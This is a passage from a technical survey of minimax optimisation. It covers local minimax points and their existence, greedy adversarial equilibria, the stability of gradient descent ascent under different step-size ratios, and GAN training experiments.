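the Schur complement at the origin is −2 + 8 = 6, so the origin is a local minimax point if both players are unconstrained. Now require y ≥ 0. The follower can still answer a positive x with y = 2x, but its best answer to a negative x is to stay at zero, which leaves a payoff of −x². The origin is no longer a local minimax point, although A, B and C have not changed. The condition of Ma and colleagues detects this because it allows only replies v ≥ 0. For u = −1, the quadratic expression is −2 − 8v − 2v², which is negative for all of them.

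If we also subtract y from the payoff, the follower's slope at the boundary is −1, so moving away from the boundary lowers its payoff to first order. The follower therefore stays there when the leader makes a small move in either direction. The leader's condition is then the same as at a local saddle point, and this point does not meet it.

When the boundary is curved, a player moving along it departs from a straight line, and if the payoff's slope is nonzero, this departure causes a second-order change in the payoff. Ma and colleagues account for this change by adding multiples of the constraint functions to f, as in the method of Lagrange multipliers, and taking second derivatives of the sum. Their method allows nonconvex sets but requires the constraints to meet a regularity condition.

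### Payoffs with kinks

Many neural networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. The payoff may then have no gradient at the point of interest, but it often has a one-sided slope in each direction. Jiang and Chen verify that these slopes exist for a two-layer ReLU network whose output passes through a smooth function.

The max-player's condition carries over directly, so the payoff's one-sided slope must not be positive in any direction the max-player is allowed to move. Requiring that the slope never be negative in the min-player's directions would be too strict. For example, if y stays at 0, the payoff f(x, y) = −|x − y| falls at a rate of 1 as x moves away from 0 in either direction. But the max-player can respond with y = x, which restores the payoff to zero, so the origin is still a local minimax point.

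Jiang and Chen therefore use a weaker notion of slope for the leader, the Clarke directional derivative, and require it to be nonnegative. It is the largest limiting value of the slopes in a given direction at points approaching x*. For −|x|, the slope to the right is −1 at zero but +1 at every point just to the left of zero, so the Clarke derivative is +1. The origin of −|x − y| satisfies this condition for the same reason.

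But so does the origin of −|x| − y², where the follower has no useful reply and the leader can lower the payoff by moving either way. The first-order condition of Ma and colleagues distinguishes the two games. At a calm local minimax point, for every direction u the leader can take, the follower must have a direction v that keeps the payoff from falling to first order when both move together. In −|x − y|, the follower can choose v = u, and the payoff stays the same. In −|x| − y², the payoff falls at the rate |u| for every v, so the origin fails the condition.

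## Do local minimax points always exist, and are they related to the global solution?

Local minimax points do not always exist, and a global minimax point need not be a local one. Jin and colleagues show that both failures can occur even when the payoff is continuous and the sets are compact, conditions that guarantee a global minimax point. In ordinary minimisation, by contrast, every global minimum is also a local one, because a point that is at least as good as all others is at least as good as its neighbours. A continuous function on a compact set therefore always has both.

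### Global minimax points that fail the local test

The cosine game from the discussion of Evtushenko's definition,

f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and −2π ≤ y ≤ 2π,

has global minimax points at (0, −π) and (0, π), and neither is stationary. At (0, −π), the min-player stays at x = 0 only because the max-player would answer a move to the right by jumping to the peak near π. The local definition does not allow such a jump. A local envelope centred on −π leaves out the second peak, so it is about 1 − 0.63x near x = 0 and falls as x increases.

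The second-order condition can also fail. If we add −0.03x² to the payoff, the global minimax points don't move and B is still −1 there, but the Schur complement becomes −0.06 + 0.04 = −0.02.

The original game has two local minimax points, at about (1, −2.94) and (−1, 2.94), on the edge of the min-player's range. At the first, the max-player is on the peak near −π, and the min-player has lowered that peak as far as it can, to 0.39. But the max-player's best reply to x = 1 is on the other peak, where the payoff is 1.65. Only x = 1 and x = −1 allow a payoff that high, whereas x = 0 limits it to 1. Both local minimax points are therefore at the min-player's worst choices of x in the global game.

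A global minimax point can even be stationary and still fail the local test. Zhang and colleagues give the example x³y on the whole plane. As in the bilinear game xy, the global minimax points are all the pairs (0, y), but here all of them are stationary. At (0, 1), however, the local envelope is

φ_ε(x) = (1 + ε)x³ for x ≥ 0, and (1 − ε)x³ for x ≤ 0.

For ε < 1, it is negative when x is negative, so the min-player gains by moving left. The max-player could prevent this only by choosing a negative y, which is more than 1 away.

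Replacing x by x³ in the bilinear game xy only relabels the min-player's choices, so the local and global minimax points stay the same. But it makes the payoff's x-derivative zero at x = 0, so (0, 1) becomes stationary. Zhang and colleagues later mistakenly cite x³y as a game with no local minimax point. The origin is one, because the envelope there, the maximum of x³y over |y| ≤ ε, is ε|x|³, which is smallest at x = 0.

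### Games with no local minimax point

Some games with no local saddle points still have local minimax points. One example is sin(x + y), where every point at which the sine equals 1 is local minimax, because the max-player can undo any small change in x by changing y by the opposite amount.

It does not solve all of them. Jin and colleagues give the counterexample

f(x, y) = y² − 2xy, with x and y both between −1 and 1.

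They leave the last step of the proof to the reader, but it is short.

1. For any fixed x, the payoff is an upward parabola in y, so the max-player's local maxima can only be at y = 1 or y = −1.
2. At y = 1, the slope in y is 2 − 2x. If x < 1, this is positive, and y = 1 is a local maximum. If x = 1, the payoff is y² − 2y, which has its minimum at y = 1, so the max-player gains by moving down.
3. Take a point (x*, 1) with x* < 1. For small ε and x near x*, y = 1 is still the best reply within ε of 1, so the local envelope is 1 − 2x. The min-player can lower it by increasing x, and has room to do so because x* < 1. The point is not local minimax.
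4. The payoff stays the same if we change the signs of both x and y, so the same argument rules out the points with y = −1.

The global envelope is 1 + 2|x|, so the global minimax points are (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a payoff of 1. The min-player won't stay at either point if it considers only nearby replies. With y at 1, it keeps increasing x, and the payoff falls towards −1. Once x reaches 1, y = 1 is no longer a local maximum, and the max-player can raise the payoff to 3 by moving y to −1. The min-player can then lower the payoff by decreasing x, and the same thing happens in the other direction.

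A nearly identical argument shows that (x − y)² on the unit square, the earlier example without a local saddle point, has no local minimax point either.

The same can happen without constraints, as Zhang and colleagues show with

f(x, y) = −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy.

This is the two-valley game from the first section with the players' roles exchanged, so the max-player now has two peaks. The global maximin points of the original game become global minimax points at (0, 1) and (0, −1), although the paper prints the coordinates in the opposite order.

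A local minimax point must be stationary. Since ∂f/∂x = −y and ∂f/∂y = −y³ + y − x, the only stationary point is the origin. But B = 1 there, so the max-player is at a local minimum and can gain by moving either way, which means the game has no local minimax point.

Here too, the min-player keeps moving until the max-player's peak disappears. If the max-player starts on the peak at y = 1 and stays on it as the min-player increases x, the peak gets lower and shifts towards zero until it vanishes at x ≈ 0.385, where the payoff is −1/12. The max-player can then climb to the other peak, at y ≈ −1.15, which raises the payoff to 2/3.

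The cosine game has local minimax points because x reaches the edge of its range long before the peak would vanish. The quartic game also gains local minimax points, at the edges, if we restrict x to between −0.2 and 0.2. Whether a local minimax point exists can therefore depend on where the constraints lie.

### When a global minimax point is also local

In all these examples, the global best replies to some nearby x are far from y*, or do not exist. If there is always a global best reply close to y*, the problem disappears. Suppose that (x*, y*) is a global minimax point and that, for every small ε, each x sufficiently close to x* has a global best reply within ε of y*. The local and global envelopes are then equal near x*, so

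φ_ε(x) = φ(x) ≥ φ(x*) = f(x*, y*) = φ_ε(x*),

and the point is local minimax.

Jin and colleagues give a sufficient condition of this kind. They assume that f is twice differentiable and that, for every x:

- every local maximum of f(x, y) in y is a global maximum;
- f is strongly concave in y near those maxima, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some fixed positive amount.

Every global minimax point is then a local minimax point. Strong concavity ensures that a small change in x moves the peak at y* only slightly, and the first assumption ensures that the peak is still a global best reply. The theorem does not guarantee that a global minimax point exists, so existence must be shown separately, for example by using compactness.

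The first assumption must hold for every x, not just for x*. In the cosine game, both peaks are global maxima when x = 0, but one peak is higher for any other x. The bilinear game xy shows why the second assumption is needed. When x = 0, every y is a global maximum, but the payoff is flat in y, and (0, 1) is a global minimax point but not a local one.

Jin and colleagues note that researchers have established such properties for several machine learning problems. The first assumption also holds whenever f is concave in y, a case a later section covers. For a general neural network, we have no reason to expect every local maximum to be global.

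In *On the Connectedness of Sublevel Sets in Invex Optimization*, Thoma, Shen and He (2026) show that every global minimax point is a global saddle point, a stronger conclusion for a narrower class of games. The games must be invex-incave, which means that for a fixed y, every point where the min-player's slope is zero is a global minimum, and for a fixed x, every point where the max-player's slope is zero is a global maximum. They also assume that moving far enough away always makes a player worse off, and that if the opponent moves a small distance d from an optimal point, some best reply lies within a fixed multiple of d of the old one.

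To see why, suppose the min-player's slope is not zero at a global minimax point. A small step downhill then lowers the payoff in proportion to the size of the step. The max-player's best reply moves by a similarly small distance, but the max-player's slope is zero, so this does not change the payoff to first order. The step therefore lowers φ, which contradicts the assumption that x* minimises it. So the point must be stationary, and in an invex-incave game every stationary point is a saddle point.

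The assumption about best replies can be hard to check directly. Thoma and colleagues show that, for payoffs with sufficiently smooth gradients and bounded sets of best replies, the assumption follows from the two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. This condition requires the squared norm of each player's gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of what that player could still gain by changing only their own move. Some nonconvex-nonconcave games satisfy it, including one whose saddle points fill a square. But the order of play makes no difference in any game that satisfies the condition, so the result does not help when the minimax and maximin values differ.

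### Why quadratic games are misleading

A game can also have a local minimax point but no global one. In the game x³ − x − y², the max-player always does best with y = 0, which leaves x³ − x. This has a local minimum at x = 1/√3 but decreases without bound as x goes to −∞. The same can happen in ordinary minimisation, and restricting the players to compact sets prevents it. Even on compact sets, a local minimax point may be far from the global solution, as in the cosine game.

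For the much simpler case of unconstrained quadratic games, Zhang and colleagues prove that a local minimax point exists if and only if a global one does, and that the local minimax points are exactly the stationary global minimax points.

There are two reasons for this. First, y* must be a local maximum at either kind of minimax point, so B ⪯ 0. Since B is the same everywhere, the payoff is concave in y for every x, and every local maximum in y is global. Second, the global envelope φ is convex. It is +∞ at any x where the max-player can raise the payoff without limit along a flat direction. For all other x, φ is quadratic, and its curvature is the restricted Schur complement, which is positive semidefinite at any minimax point. Every local minimum of φ is therefore global.

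Zhang and colleagues call this "hidden convexity", because f itself may not be convex in x. For example, −½x² + xy is concave in x, but its envelope, which is 0 at x = 0 and +∞ everywhere else, is convex.

Every unconstrained quadratic game belongs to one of four types:

| Stationary points | Minimax points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| none | none, local or global | x + y |
| at least one | none, local or global | −x² − y² |
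| at least one | local and global points are the same | −(3/2)x² + 2xy − (1/2)y² |
| at least one | every local point is global, but some global points are not local | xy |

The last type requires B to be singular. Global optimality then only requires the min-player's slope to be zero in directions where the max-player has no flat reply. For example, in xy the min-player's slope at (0, 1) is 1, but the min-player cannot exploit this in the global game by decreasing x, because the max-player can respond by making y as negative as it likes.

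Researchers often use quadratic games as examples of nonconvex-nonconcave games, partly because every smooth payoff is approximately quadratic near a stationary point. Quadratic games are therefore useful for studying how an algorithm behaves near such a point, but they are poor models for questions about existence or the global solution. Smooth games in general can have a global minimax point without a local one, as in the quartic game, or a local one without a global one, as in the game with payoff x³ − x − y².

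The pattern can fail when a quadratic game has constraints. The quadratic payoff y² − 2xy has no minimax points on the whole plane because y² grows without limit. When restricted to a square, it has two global minimax points but no local ones. Quadratic games on a box are also hard to solve in general, as a later section explains.

### Greedy adversarial equilibrium

*Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium* (Mangoubi and Vishnoi, 2020) proposes a solution concept that exists in every bounded, sufficiently smooth game without constraints. The max-player may move any distance from its current y, but only along a greedy path. On such a path, the payoff must never fall faster than ε, and at every point it must either rise faster than ε or curve upwards by more than √(Lε), where L bounds how quickly the second derivatives of f can change. The max-player can therefore increase the payoff and leave local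 minima, but it cannot pass through a large drop in payoff to reach a higher maximum.

The greedy max function g_ε(x, y), which replaces the local envelope, is the highest payoff that the max-player can reach against x along greedy paths from y. At a greedy adversarial equilibrium, y* is approximately a local maximum of f(x*, y), and x* is approximately a local minimum of g_ε(x, y*).

The second condition needs care because a small change in x can open or close a path to a much higher peak. In one of their examples, this makes the greedy max function jump by 0.77 even though f is smooth. They therefore cap the function at its value at x* and average it over random shifts of x with standard deviation σ. The resulting function is smooth, and x* qualifies if the function's slope there is at most ε and its curvature there is at least −√ε in every direction. Without the cap, averaging could move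 a minimum and make an exact local minimum fail the test.

They prove existence with an algorithm that finds an equilibrium:

1. From the current pair (x, y), the algorithm can simulate the max-player's reply to any x′ by climbing from y until it reaches an approximate local maximum. The payoff there is h(x′, y).
2. The min-player looks for an x′ that lowers h by at least a fixed amount. Since h may jump, it estimates a downhill direction from the values of h at random nearby points.
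3. The max-player moves to the local maximum found in the simulation. This does not change h, because a new climb from that point would stop immediately.

The value of h falls by at least a fixed amount each round, and the payoff is bounded, so the process must stop. The endless cycle in y² − 2xy cannot occur, because the min-player takes the max-player's climb into account before it moves. From any starting point, the algorithm finds an equilibrium with probability at least 9/10. The number of evaluations is polynomial in the dimension, 1/ε, 1/σ, L and the bound on the payoff.

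The guarantee is limited, partly because the conditions are only approximate. For example, the payoff arctan x, which does not depend on y, has no local minimax point. But its slope tends to zero as x goes to ±∞, so any x far enough from zero satisfies the conditions, including large positive values where the payoff is close to its upper bound.

Mangoubi and Vishnoi also give a game that has greedy adversarial equilibria but no approximate local saddle points. They call the latter approximate "local min-max points", but these are different from the local minimax points of Jin and colleagues. The payoff has the form g(x + y) − p(x), where g is a row of hills and p is a row of bumps, one of them at x = 0. One of the equilibria, (0, 2), is a global minimax point. It is also a strict local minimax point, because the Schur complement there is 2 and B is about −4. The example therefore shows an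 advantage of greedy adversarial equilibria over local saddle points, but not over local minimax points.

A greedy adversarial equilibrium need not be a global solution either. In the same game, (0, −2) is an equilibrium where the max-player is on a hill of height 1.2, although another hill has height 2. The min-player is protected only against opponents that search greedily from y*, and a stronger opponent could do more damage. Mangoubi and Vishnoi defend the assumption of a greedy opponent by arguing that the adversary in many applications is itself an algorithm with limited computing power. The equilibrium their method finds also depends on where it starts.

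Their theorem does not apply to games with constraints, such as y² − 2xy on a square, but that game shows how much the assumption about the opponent matters. Starting from y = 1, a min-player that anticipates greedy replies would increase x and stop just before a greedy max-player could reach y = −1, which would bring the payoff close to −1. An opponent that could jump straight to y = −1 would raise the payoff to almost 3, whereas at the global solution x = 0 it never exceeds 1.

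## Where does gradient descent ascent settle, and what does the ratio of step sizes change?

Gradient descent ascent (GDA) is the simplest method for min-max games. At each step, both players move along their own slope:

x ← x − (η/γ) ∂f/∂x,

y ← y + η ∂f/∂y.

The step-size ratio γ is the max-player's step size, η, divided by the min-player's. With γ = 10, the max-player moves ten times as far as the min-player for the same slope. Jin and colleagues note that, for small η, using a ratio of γ has much the same effect as giving the max-player γ steps for every step of the min-player.

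GDA stays at any stationary point it starts from, because both slopes are zero there. It reaches such a point from elsewhere only if the players return to it after a small disturbance. Whether they return depends on the step-size ratio γ, which does not appear in the definitions of local saddle points and local minimax points.

### Testing whether a point attracts GDA

As η goes to zero, the path of GDA approaches a smooth flow:

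dx/dt = −(1/γ) ∂f/∂x, dy/dt = ∂f/∂y.

Near a stationary point, the slopes are approximately linear in the displacement (u, v) from that point, so the displacement changes at the rate J_γ(u, v). The Jacobian J_γ has the blocks −A/γ and −C/γ in its top row and Cᵀ and B in its bottom row. An eigenvalue a + bi of this matrix describes a motion that grows or shrinks like eᵃᵗ while rotating at speed b. The point is stable, meaning that it attracts the flow from all nearby starts, if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and unstable if some eigenvalue has a positive real part.

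The same test works for GDA with small steps. Each step multiplies the displacement by approximately I + ηJ_γ, so the component belonging to an eigenvalue λ changes in size by the factor |1 + ηλ|. Since

|1 + ηλ|² = 1 + 2η Re λ + η²|λ|²,

the factor is below 1 for small η if Re λ is negative, and above 1 for every η if λ is nonzero and Re λ is zero or positive. Reducing both step sizes together cannot stabilise an unstable point, but changing their ratio may. GDA with small steps also almost never ends at an unstable point, because the starting points that lead there have total volume zero.

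When x and y are single numbers, we do not need to compute the eigenvalues. Both have negative real parts exactly when their sum is negative and their product is positive, which gives two conditions:

B < A/γ and C² > AB.

Only the first depends on the ratio.

### Strict local saddle points are stable at every ratio

At a strict local saddle point, A ≻ 0 and B ≺ 0. To see why such a point is always stable, consider the weighted squared distance γ‖u‖² + ‖v‖². Under the linearised flow, it changes at the rate

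−2uᵀAu − 2uᵀCv + 2vᵀCᵀu + 2vᵀBv = −2uᵀAu + 2vᵀBv.

The two terms with C cancel because the interaction pushes one player away from the point exactly as much as it pulls the other towards it. The rest of the expression is negative for every nonzero displacement, so the players approach the point at any ratio of step sizes. Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas proved this for equal steps, and Jin and colleagues extended it to all ratios.

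### A local minimax point that needs a fast max-player

The origin of −(3/2)x² + 2xy − (1/2)y² is a local minimax point but not a local saddle point. Here A = −3, B = −1 and C = 2. The second condition holds because 4 > 3. The first becomes −1 < −3/γ, so the origin is stable only if γ > 3.

The flow shows why:

dx/dt = (3x − 2y)/γ, dy/dt = 2x − y.

If y stays at 0, the min-player moves away from the origin, because the objective has a local maximum at x = 0. The max-player moves toward its best reply, y = 2x, and the min-player turns back once y exceeds 1.5x. If the max-player is too slow, the min-player moves further away before the max-player catches up.

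| γ | Eigenvalues of J_γ | Flow near the origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (twice) | moves away |
| 2 | 0.25 ± 0.66i | spirals outwards |
| 3 | ±0.58i | circles |
| 4 | −0.13 ± 0.48i | spirals inwards |
| 9 | −0.33 (twice) | approaches without circling |
| 100 | −0.96 and −0.010 | approaches slowly |

Just above the threshold, GDA converges only with small steps. For ratios between 3 and 9, η has to be less than γ − 3, so at γ = 3.1 it must be below 0.1. With η fixed, convergence is fastest at γ = 9 and slows at larger ratios because the min-player's steps shrink.

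For any strict local minimax point with scalar x and y and negative A, the threshold for the step-size ratio is A/B, which goes to infinity as B approaches zero. When B is close to zero, the minimax test is easier to pass, but the max-player responds slowly compared with how fast the min-player moves away, so GDA needs a larger ratio to converge there.

### Stable points where a player has chosen badly

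Now reverse the signs of the two squared terms:

f(x, y) = (3/2)x² + 2xy + (1/2)y².

At the origin, A = 3, B = 1 and C = 2. With x fixed at 0, the payoff is y²/2, so the max-player gains by moving either way, and the origin is neither a local saddle point nor a local minimax point. It is a local maximin point because, when the max-player moves first, the min-player's best reply is x = −2y/3, and the resulting payoff, −y²/6, is largest at y = 0.

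The first stability condition is now 1 < 3/γ, so the origin is stable only if γ < 3. With equal steps, GDA converges to the origin. If the max-player starts to climb, the min-player moves towards x = −2y/3 quickly enough to reverse the max-player's slope, and the max-player returns to its local minimum. In adversarial training, this would mean that the attacker settles on an attack weaker than the nearby alternatives.

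GDA can also settle at a point that is not locally optimal for either order of play. To construct one, give each player two numbers and add a second game in separate variables:

(3/2)x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + (1/2)y₁² − (1/2)x₂² + 2x₂y₂ − (3/2)y₂².

The last three terms form a game with a local minimax point at its origin. Its threshold is (−1)/(−3) = 1/3, so equal step sizes (γ = 1) are enough to make that point stable. Since the two games do not interact, the origin of the sum is stable when both parts are stable, which includes γ = 1. But the origin is neither a local minimax point, because the max-player could gain by changing y₁, nor a local maximin point, because the min-player could gain by changing x₂.

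| Payoff | The origin is | Stable for |
|---|---|---|
| x² − y² | a local saddle point | every γ |
| −(3/2)x² + 2xy − (1/2)y² | local minimax only | γ > 3 |
| (3/2)x² + 2xy + (1/2)y² | local maximin only | γ < 3 |
| −(1/2)x² + 2xy − (3/2)y² | local minimax only | γ > 1/3 |
| the sum of the previous two, in separate variables | neither | 1/3 < γ < 3 |

Jin and colleagues show that no single ratio avoids these problems in all games. For any γ chosen in advance, the game

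−x² + (2/√γ)xy − y²/(2γ)

has a strict local minimax point at the origin that is unstable at that ratio. Its threshold is A/B = 2γ, twice the chosen ratio. They construct similar games in which the chosen ratio makes a point stable although it is neither local minimax nor local maximin.

### What happens as the ratio grows

For a given game, large ratios do give the right answer, apart from degenerate points, where B is not invertible. Jin and colleagues proved two statements for every twice-differentiable payoff:

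- Every strict local minimax point is stable at all sufficiently large ratios.
- If a point is stable at arbitrarily large ratios, it is either a strict local minimax point or degenerate.

The proof compares the eigenvalues of J_γ with those of B and the Schur complement S = A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ, which gives the min-player's curvature once the max-player replies. Suppose that B is invertible and that (u, v) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Then

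−(Au + Cv) = γλu and Cᵀu + Bv = λv.

When γ is large, the eigenvalues fall into two groups.

1. In the fast group, λ does not shrink to zero. The first equation then forces u towards zero, because γλ is large, and the second becomes Bv ≈ λv. These eigenvalues approach those of B and describe how the max-player adjusts while the min-player barely moves.
2. In the slow group, λ shrinks in proportion to 1/γ. The right side of the second equation becomes negligible, so v ≈ −B⁻¹Cᵀu, which is the max-player's best reply to u. Putting this into the first equation gives −Su ≈ γλu, so λ is approximately −s/γ for some eigenvalue s of S.

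Stability at large ratios therefore requires B to have only negative eigenvalues and S to have no negative ones. S also cannot have a zero eigenvalue, because J_γ would then have one at every ratio. Together, these are exactly the conditions for a strict local minimax point. In the game with A = −3, where B = −1 and S = 1, the approximation at γ = 100 gives eigenvalues of −1 and −0.01, close to the exact values in the table.

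The exception for degenerate points is necessary. At the origin of ½x² + xy + y⁴, A and C are 1 and B is 0, so both stability conditions hold at every ratio. But with x fixed at 0 the payoff is y⁴, so the max-player is at a local minimum. The y⁴ term does not affect the stability conditions because it contributes nothing to the Jacobian at the origin.

By symmetry, as γ goes to zero, the stable points become the strict local maximin points, except those where A is not invertible. The step-size ratio thus acts like an order of play. A fast max-player can respond to each of the min-player's small moves, as a follower would, while a slow one in effect commits first.

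### A finite threshold

An infinite ratio is unusable because the min-player would never move, but Fiez and Ratliff showed that a finite ratio is enough. They prove that a stationary point where B and S are both invertible is a strict local minimax point if and only if there is a finite threshold γ* such that the point is stable at every ratio above γ*. At a strict local saddle point, γ* = 0. If a game has finitely many strict local minimax points, any ratio above the largest of their thresholds makes all of them stable.

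This is consistent with the counterexamples of Jin and colleagues, who fix the ratio and then look for a game in which it fails. Fiez and Ratliff start from a given game and look for a ratio that works.

A second theorem covers points that GDA should avoid, namely those that are stable with equal steps but are not strict local minimax points. If B is invertible at such a point, there is a finite ratio above which the point is always unstable. Fiez and Ratliff state the theorem without this condition, but their proof needs it. The origin of ½x² + xy + y⁴ is a counterexample when B is not invertible, because it is stable at every ratio.

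The game that Adolphs and colleagues used to show GDA converging to the wrong point,

2x² + y² + 4xy + (4/3)y³ − (1/4)y⁴,

illustrates the practical value of these results. At the origin, A = 4 and B = 2, so the origin is stable only if γ < 2. The third stationary point is unstable at every ratio, and the local saddle point is stable at every ratio. At any ratio above 2, the local saddle point is therefore the only stable point, and GDA no longer needs the second derivatives that CESP uses to escape from the origin.

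### How to compute the threshold

As γ changes, the eigenvalues of J_γ move continuously, so a point can gain or lose stability only when an eigenvalue crosses the imaginary axis. An eigenvalue cannot cross at zero, because the determinant of J_γ is a nonzero multiple of det B · det S. Eigenvalues must therefore cross in a pair, iω and −iω.

Fiez and Ratliff use this fact to turn the search for γ* into an eigenvalue problem. They build a larger matrix whose eigenvalues are the sums of pairs of eigenvalues of J_γ. Its determinant, which control theorists call a guard map, is a polynomial in γ that is zero whenever two eigenvalues of J_γ sum to zero. Beyond the largest positive root, no eigenvalue can cross the imaginary axis. By the limit theorem, a strict local minimax point is stable for large enough γ, so this root is γ*. If there is no positive root, the point is stable at every ratio.

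They also show that the roots are the eigenvalues of a matrix with nm rows, where n and m are the numbers of variables of the two players. When x and y are single numbers, this matrix is the number A/B. For two networks with a million parameters each, it would have 10¹² rows, so the calculation is only practical for small games. The calculation also requires A, B and C at the point, which we don't know until we have found the point.

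Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, give a bound that needs less information. Let L be an upper bound on the sizes of A, B and C at a strict local minimax point, let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of −B, and let κ = L/μ. The number κ is large when some direction of the max-player's problem is much flatter than L allows. They prove that a ratio of 2κ is always enough for GDA to converge from nearby starts, and that a ratio of κ or less can fail. Their example of failure is

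−(L/2)x² + Lxy − (μ/2)y²,

where the threshold A/B is exactly κ. This is a worst-case result, and many points need a much smaller ratio, including strict local saddle points, which need none.

Li and colleagues also bound the number of steps needed to reduce the error by a given factor. Once the step-size ratio γ reaches 2κ, the bound grows in proportion to γ, so choosing a very large γ to be safe slows convergence. Choosing γ still requires estimating κ at an unknown point, and κ goes to infinity as that point becomes degenerate.

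### The ratio also affects which point GDA reaches

Stability only describes how GDA behaves near a point. When several points are stable, the ratio can determine which one GDA reaches from a given start. Fiez and Ratliff studied a two-dimensional game with eleven stationary points, including one strict local saddle point and two other strict local minimax points, both with a threshold of 1. From the start (−10, −2), GDA with equal steps went to the local saddle point at about (10.57, −8.95). With larger ratios, it went to the local minimax point at about (−11.03, −11.03), which is much closer to the start.

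In another of their games, a point that was neither local minimax nor local maximin was stable at ratios between 1/2 and 2. From one start, GDA converged to that point at γ = 0.75, circled near it at γ = 2, and reached a nearby local saddle point at γ = 5 and γ = 12. These simulations agree with the theory, but they do not show how to choose a ratio that leads to a better solution.

### Experiments with GANs

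GAN designers used unequal step sizes before these results. Heusel and colleagues reported in 2017 that separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator improved image quality on several datasets. Other designers gave the discriminator several updates for each generator update.

Fiez and Ratliff tested ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA at 32 by 32 pixels. They kept the generator's initial learning rate at 0.0001 and varied the discriminator's. They also penalised the discriminator for steep slopes on real images, with a penalty weight of 1 or 10. The table shows the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones; lower is better. Each score is the mean of three runs after 150,000 updates, using a running average of the generator's weights.

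| Dataset and penalty weight | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 | γ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, weight 10 | 26.29 | 22.36 | 21.62 | 22.52 |
| CIFAR-10, weight 1 | 24.60 | 21.05 | 19.49 | 20.27 |
| CelebA, weight 10 | 7.07 | 6.05 | 5.93 | 6.43 |
| CelebA, weight 1 | 7.01 | 5.86 | 5.59 | 5.70 |

A step-size ratio of γ = 4 gave the best score in every row, and most of the improvement came from raising the ratio from 1 to 2. After 300,000 updates with a penalty weight of 1, the CIFAR-10 score was 22.40 at γ = 1, 17.72 at γ = 4 and 18.45 at γ = 8. The advantage of γ = 4 over equal steps is many times the standard error, but its advantage over γ = 8 is less certain, at about two standard errors in the second row.

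These experiments are good evidence that the ratio matters, but not that GDA needed to cross a stability threshold. Fiez and Ratliff proved that, under common assumptions about GANs, this penalty makes the point where the generator matches the data stable at every ratio. If those assumptions hold, a larger ratio helped by speeding up training, not by making the point stable. The experiments cannot separate the effect of the ratio from that of a higher discriminator learning rate. Training also differed from plain GDA, because the game was not exactly zero-sum and the optimiser, RMSprop, rescales each parameter's steps.

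In the Dirac-GAN, a toy model in which each network has one parameter, the effect of the ratio depends on the penalty. Without a penalty, GDA circles the solution at every ratio. With a penalty weight of 0.3, GDA converged faster at a ratio of 8 than at 16, even though its path at 8 still rotated. With a weight of 1, raising the ratio above 1 only slowed convergence. Becker, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, find a similar dependence for GANs with a kernel-based discriminator. In their local analysis, changing the learning rates, the regularisation or the kernel's width can switch GDA between convergence, oscillation and divergence.

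Equal step sizes can also work well. Li and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a learning rate of 0.001 for both networks, and reported fast convergence to a good generator. A worst-case ratio of order κ may therefore be far larger than necessary for a particular GAN.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 also give little support for making the discriminator as fast as possible. *EmbeddGAN* (2026) replaces the discriminator with an embedding network. On CelebA, one embedding update per generator update worked best, and the FID rose from 43.15 with three updates to 47.45 with five and 131.36 with ten. *Fast-Slow Co-advancing Optimizer* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the discriminator's step size during training, reducing it when the discriminator learns too quickly for the generator.

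In *Deciding When to Switch*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed update ratio with a statistical test. They train one network until the test indicates that it has made enough progress, then switch to the other. Their method matched or outperformed the best fixed ratios on synthetic data and image benchmarks.

The local stability theory assumes that the players are already close to a stationary point, so it cannot predict one likely cause of these results. Early in training, the generator is far from any solution, and a discriminator that separates real from generated samples almost perfectly can have nearly flat outputs, which leave the generator little slope to follow.

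### When GDA fails to settle

Even if a point is stable, GDA is guaranteed to converge to it only from starting points within some neighbourhood, which Fiez and Ratliff acknowledge may be arbitrarily small. From further away, GDA may end at another point or never settle.

Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, shows that this can happen in a game with only one stationary point. The game satisfies the two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition described in the previous section, and its stationary point is a global saddle point. The flow with equal speeds converges to that point from nearby starts but circles it forever from a region of other starts. The same can happen even if the payoff is strongly convex in x. Mourrat proves this only for the continuous flow, but expects it to hold for GDA with discrete steps too.

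A larger ratio can prevent this kind of cycling. Under the two-sided condition, earlier work proved convergence from any start for versions of GDA that separate the players' speeds enough. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, determines how large the ratio must be when only the max-player's problem satisfies the condition. Here κ uses the constant from that condition in place of μ. The ratio must grow in proportion to κ² to guarantee that GDA finds a point where the global envelope φ has a small slope, whatever the game and the start. Ratios of a smaller order fail in some games, and larger ones increase the number of steps needed. If κ = 100, local convergence needs a ratio in the hundreds at most, but the global guarantee needs one of order 10,000.

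No ratio helps if the game has no stable point. Take the earlier example without a local minimax point,

f(x, y) = −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy.

Its only stationary point is the origin, where A = 0 and B = 1, so it is unstable at every ratio. The flow is

dx/dt = y/γ, dy/dt = y − y³ − x,

which is a form of the van der Pol equation, a standard model of electrical oscillators. For every γ, it has a single closed cycle, and the players approach that cycle from any start except the origin. When γ is large, the players repeat the chase described earlier, in which the max-player switches peaks each time the min-player removes the one it is on. A larger ratio slows the cycle down but doesn't stop it.

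GDA can also fail to converge to a point that meets both definitions of local optimality, such as the origin of f(x, y) = xy, which is degenerate. The eigenvalues there are ±i/√γ, so the flow circles the origin at every ratio. With discrete steps, each update multiplies γx² + y² by 1 + η²/γ, so the iterates spiral outwards however small the steps are.

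## Which gradient methods reach the local minimax points that gradient descent ascent misses?

The payoff −x² + xy, which appeared in an earlier example multiplied by a smooth bump, has a local minimax point at the origin, but GDA cannot converge to it at any step-size ratio. The results about large ratios do not apply because the origin is degenerate (B = 0).

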